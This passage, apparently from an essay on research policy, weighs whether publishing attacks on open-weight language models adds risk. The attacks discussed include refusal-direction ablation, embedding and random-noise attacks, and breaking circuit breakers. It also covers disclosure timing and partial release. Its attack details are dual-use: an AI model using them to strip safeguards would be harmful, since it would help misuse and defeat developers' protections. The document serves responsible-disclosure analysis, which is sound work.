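If $N(1,1)$ is larger than $N(1,0)$, some people succeeded at misuse who would have failed without the paper. They also needed the release, because without it there is nothing to attack and $N(0,1)$ is close to zero. Their misuse therefore can't be attributed to the developer alone.

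### The case that publication adds risk

Researchers often try to make attacks cheaper and simpler, which opens them to people who could not use the earlier methods. Arditi and colleagues could remove the refusals of a model with 70 billion weights for less than $5 of computing, and attacks that add random noise don't require finding the refusal direction.

Publishing an attack's code lets more people use it than publishing the paper alone. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that code helps less skilled people most, because skilled ones can rebuild it from the paper. The code that Dubey and colleagues released runs the rival attacks in their study as well as their own, so people don't have to implement the older methods either.

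Publishing an attack on an open-weight model has lasting effects because developers cannot repair the copies people already have. A flaw in ordinary software usually becomes less useful to attackers as users install the patch, but an attack on a particular model file works just as well years later, when more people know about it.

Publishing a new embedding attack may add very little risk, even if the attack needs little compute. The main reason is that most people who want a model without refusals have easier options, such as downloading one ready-made.

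Defenders can also use this knowledge. Searching for a harmful perturbation is itself a step in adversarial training, so a defender can use almost everything in a paper on continuous attacks. By contrast, Shevlane and Dafoe note that a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that openness in general also helps defenders, because more people can examine an open-weight model in depth, which helps developers fix flaws in later releases.

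Large developers may not need publication to learn about these attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe expect big technology companies to be among those most likely to make such discoveries themselves. Smaller developers and academic researchers probably learn more from publication.

### The case that it depends on timing and novelty

Both arguments can be right about different papers. When the only known way to remove a safeguard is slow and difficult, the first quick, easy method could help attackers a lot. Once many such methods are known, another one hardly helps them, and it is less useful as a warning because developers already know that the safeguard is weak. A later paper can still matter to both attackers and developers if it defeats a safeguard that had withstood all earlier attacks.

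Before a release, a developer can respond to a finding by strengthening the model, filtering the training data and retraining, or withholding the weights. After the release, the finding can only affect the next model. Published evidence that a safeguard is superficial can also help justify a more expensive one. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, introduces its case for filtering training data with a passage from earlier research, which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities.

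This position is sensible but hard to apply. Researchers cannot always tell whether their method will matter, since they don't know what others have found and kept private or what tools people will build later. Outsiders also rarely have a model's weights before release. They can test an earlier model from the same developer, but the new one may have different weaknesses.

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging the family of methods that a paper is likely to lead to, rather than each paper on its own. For example, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, critics said the model was of little use for propaganda because its output was hard to direct. Researchers soon began to solve that problem.

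They also reject two common excuses for publishing: that another group would soon publish the same thing, and that the paper adds little to the existing literature. Instead, they say, researchers should ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. This is good advice for setting a common rule, because each group could otherwise justify publishing by pointing to the others. It is less useful for predicting the effect of one paper, because if a rival group will publish in six months, keeping quiet can delay the harm by at most six months.

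### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse an open-weight model and have the hardware to run it. In one case, many methods for removing refusals already exist, and 60% of them succeed. In the other, no easy method is known, and only 5% of the people succeed. In both cases, researchers then publish a new attack.

| | Many methods known | No easy method known |
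|---|---|---|
| People who succeed without the new attack | 600 (60%) | 50 (5%) |
| People who succeed with it | 620 (62%) | 400 (40%) |
| Added by publication | 20 | 350 |
| Prevented if the developer had kept the weights | 620 | 400 |
| Fall in success on a later model needed to break even | 2 points | 35 points |
| The same, if each success with the later model does five times as much harm | 0.4 points | 7 points |

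The last two rows compare the harm with a possible benefit. Suppose that the paper leads a developer to protect its next model better, and that the same 1,000 people try to misuse that one too. If publication added $A$ successes on the old model, and a success with the new model does $w$ times as much harm, publication breaks even when the protection lowers the success rate on the new model by

$$d = \frac{A}{1000\,w}$$

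In the first case, therefore, a small improvement in later models could outweigh the harm. In the second, the benefit could outweigh the harm only if the defence were very effective or the later model were much more dangerous than the old one.

The benefit of publishing is easy to overestimate. If the old model is good enough for half of these people, that half has no reason to attack the new one, and the required fall in the success rate doubles. In the second case, with equal harm per success, the required fall would be 70 percentage points, which is impossible if only 40% can succeed now. A defence that stops text attacks may also do little against people who have the weights, as the embedding attack on the circuit-breaking models showed. And if a private warning would have led the developer to install the same protection, that protection is not a benefit of publishing.

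The harm is also easy to underestimate. The table keeps the number of people fixed, but a convenient tool may attract people who would otherwise not have tried. If it brings in another 100 in the first case, 682 people succeed, so publication adds 82 instead of 20. Small increases can also accumulate. If ten papers each raised the success rate by two points, they would together take it from 60% to 80%, and 200 more people would succeed, although each paper added only 20.

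For older models without special defences, continuous attacks probably resemble the first case, because fine-tuning and ablation already work well. The second case is more plausible for a future model that resists those methods, or for people who lack the skill to use them. The actual percentages are unknown in both cases.

### What researchers say about the risk

In the impact statement of the early version of *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues write that robustness is still unsolved after a decade of research and that technical solutions seem insufficient for now. They therefore treat awareness as a key strategy, which they hope will discourage irresponsible use of language models in critical sectors and reduce the threat from malicious actors. They also recommend using embedding attacks to find weaknesses before deployment.

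This is a good reason to tell companies and governments about the weakness, but a weaker reason to expect publication to produce a defence, since Shevlane and Dafoe count having an effective solution available among the main conditions for defenders to benefit. The statement does not discuss whether the attack could also help malicious users, although the paper presents it as needing less computation than fine-tuning and comes with code. Elsewhere in the paper, Schwinn and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if its workings are public, to argue for testing unlearned models under repeated attack. The principle is a sound standard for designing a safeguard, but it doesn't show that publishing an attack on a weak safeguard is harmless.

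Arditi and colleagues ask most directly whether their work enables new harms, and they compare it with fine-tuning, which is the right kind of baseline. They concede that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards but believe it does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. They expect the risk from misuse to grow as models improve, and hope that agreement about the limits of current safeguards will inform policy.

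Their forecast now looks too low in one respect, because a free tool based on refusal ablation later became the most popular way to make modified models. They may still have been right about harm, since people might have used another method, and many of the modified models may never have hurt anyone. The idea was also partly public before the paper, because two of its authors had posted early experiments on refusal in Llama 2 online in 2023. But the case shows that a method that seems like a small step to researchers can become much more important once someone turns it into a tool.

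In their impact statement, Che and colleagues say they expect their work to make evaluations more rigorous, which they consider valuable for managing risk. They do not mention misuse or any other harm. They released 64 models from their unlearning experiments. These probably add little risk, because all are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and anyone can download the original with its knowledge of biology intact.

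The 2026 study of random noise includes statements on reproducibility and the use of AI, but no ethics statement in the main text or appendix. Dubey and colleagues argue that simple attacks reveal safety problems and can help people design better protections, and they suggest using noise to generate unsafe examples for training hosted models. But they mainly ask whether a simpler, faster and cheaper attack exists, and never discuss who else might benefit from one. This omission doesn't indicate how large the risk is. Their attack may add little risk, given the alternatives, but readers have to judge that for themselves.

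All these researchers were assessing their own work, and researchers have professional reasons to publish. Their statements are much more useful for the arguments they contain than as independent estimates of the risk.

### Why telling the developer first helps less

In computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before they tell the public. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the maker can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch fully fixes the flaw. Many programs then update themselves, and a website's owner can fix the site for every visitor at once. By the time the researchers publish, the flaw is much less useful to attackers.

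Developers can't patch an open-weight model the way they patch ordinary software, because a more resistant version takes longer to make and may not work. People running ordinary software usually want the patch because they are the potential victims, but someone running an open-weight model may be the attacker and prefer the vulnerable version.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a closer parallel from 2003, when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time, though the owners at least had a reason to do so.

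There may also be too many developers to tell privately. The six models in the random-noise study come from six different organisations, and an attack on a general weakness could work on many more models. Telling all of their developers about the attack would be close to publishing it.

Early notice is still useful in some situations:

- A developer that is about to release a model can test it and postpone the release.
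- A company that serves an open-weight model can add filters or switch to a stronger version.
- A hosted service can fix a weakness that an attacker found by using an open model.
- Users of a republished model with an altered embedding are the victims of the attack, so they would want to replace their copy.

Researchers disagree about how often attacks transfer from open to hosted models. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) warns that white-box attacks sometimes transfer even to unrelated models, so openness may make all models less safe. Arditi and colleagues said the transfer of optimised prompts to hosted models was unclear. When researchers have evidence that an attack transfers, it makes sense to tell the provider before publishing, for the same reasons as in ordinary software. The team that hijacked voice agents with altered recordings did this, informing Mistral AI and Microsoft.

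### Choices between full publication and silence

Researchers can publish an insight without publishing everything that others need to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe list several levels of disclosure, from basic results through detailed results, code, data and trained models to easy-to-use tools. They recommend comparing the effects of each level before choosing one.

**Withholding code** mainly slows down people with little skill, while experts can still check the idea by writing their own program. It works best for complicated attacks. The random-noise attack is so simple that its description is almost enough to reproduce it. Dubey and colleagues also report using AI tools to implement the methods in their study, so writing the missing code may no longer require much skill. Withholding code also makes errors harder to find, which matters in this field because success rates depend heavily on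 the number of attempts and the choice of judge.

A paper can withhold its attack settings, such as the amount of noise or the layer to change, and still make its scientific argument. An attacker would then have to experiment, because a poor choice can turn a model's answers into nonsense. But the experiments may be short, since Dubey and colleagues describe finding the noise level for a model as computationally easy. Withholding the settings therefore gives little protection against a simple attack, and it makes the result harder for other researchers to confirm.

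**Delaying publication** helps most when someone has a specific use for the time, such as a developer about to release a model. Otherwise, it is unclear when the delay should end, because there is no patch to wait for. Others may also publish first. While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, two master's students replicated the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them criticised OpenAI for waiting several months, when delays in software security are often about one month.

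A long delay in publishing an attack on an old model could make the attack irrelevant if attackers have moved on to newer models. It could also leave developers unaware that their newer models share the weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that is right, someone could release an open-weight model as capable as today's best closed models, with the weakness still in it, before a year-long delay ends.

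**Reporting an attack's results but not releasing a usable tool** can warn the public that a safeguard fails without explaining how to defeat it. Che and colleagues did this with the UK AI Security Institute's private attacks and with Cascade, an attack owned by the company Haize Labs. Readers learn how well the attacks worked but cannot run them from the paper, so they cannot check the results, and other developers cannot use the attacks to test their own models. The report may still help attackers a little, because knowing that an attack exists makes it more worthwhile to search for one.

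Researchers can reduce the problem of trust by giving a few people access to the full material. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of other weaknesses in language models, makes sanitised prompts and scoring rules public, but only peer reviewers and affected providers can receive the full transcripts. The study also proposes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal that lets a reviewer confirm that nobody has changed the files.

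The hard part of such an arrangement for attacks on open-weight models is deciding whom to include. Anyone who adapts a model for their own product may need to test it, and that is far too many people for a confidential list. A short list of developers and reviewers would make the attacks easier to keep secret but exclude most of the independent researchers who might find mistakes in a defence. The longer search that defeated the circuit breakers, for example, came from outside the team that built them.
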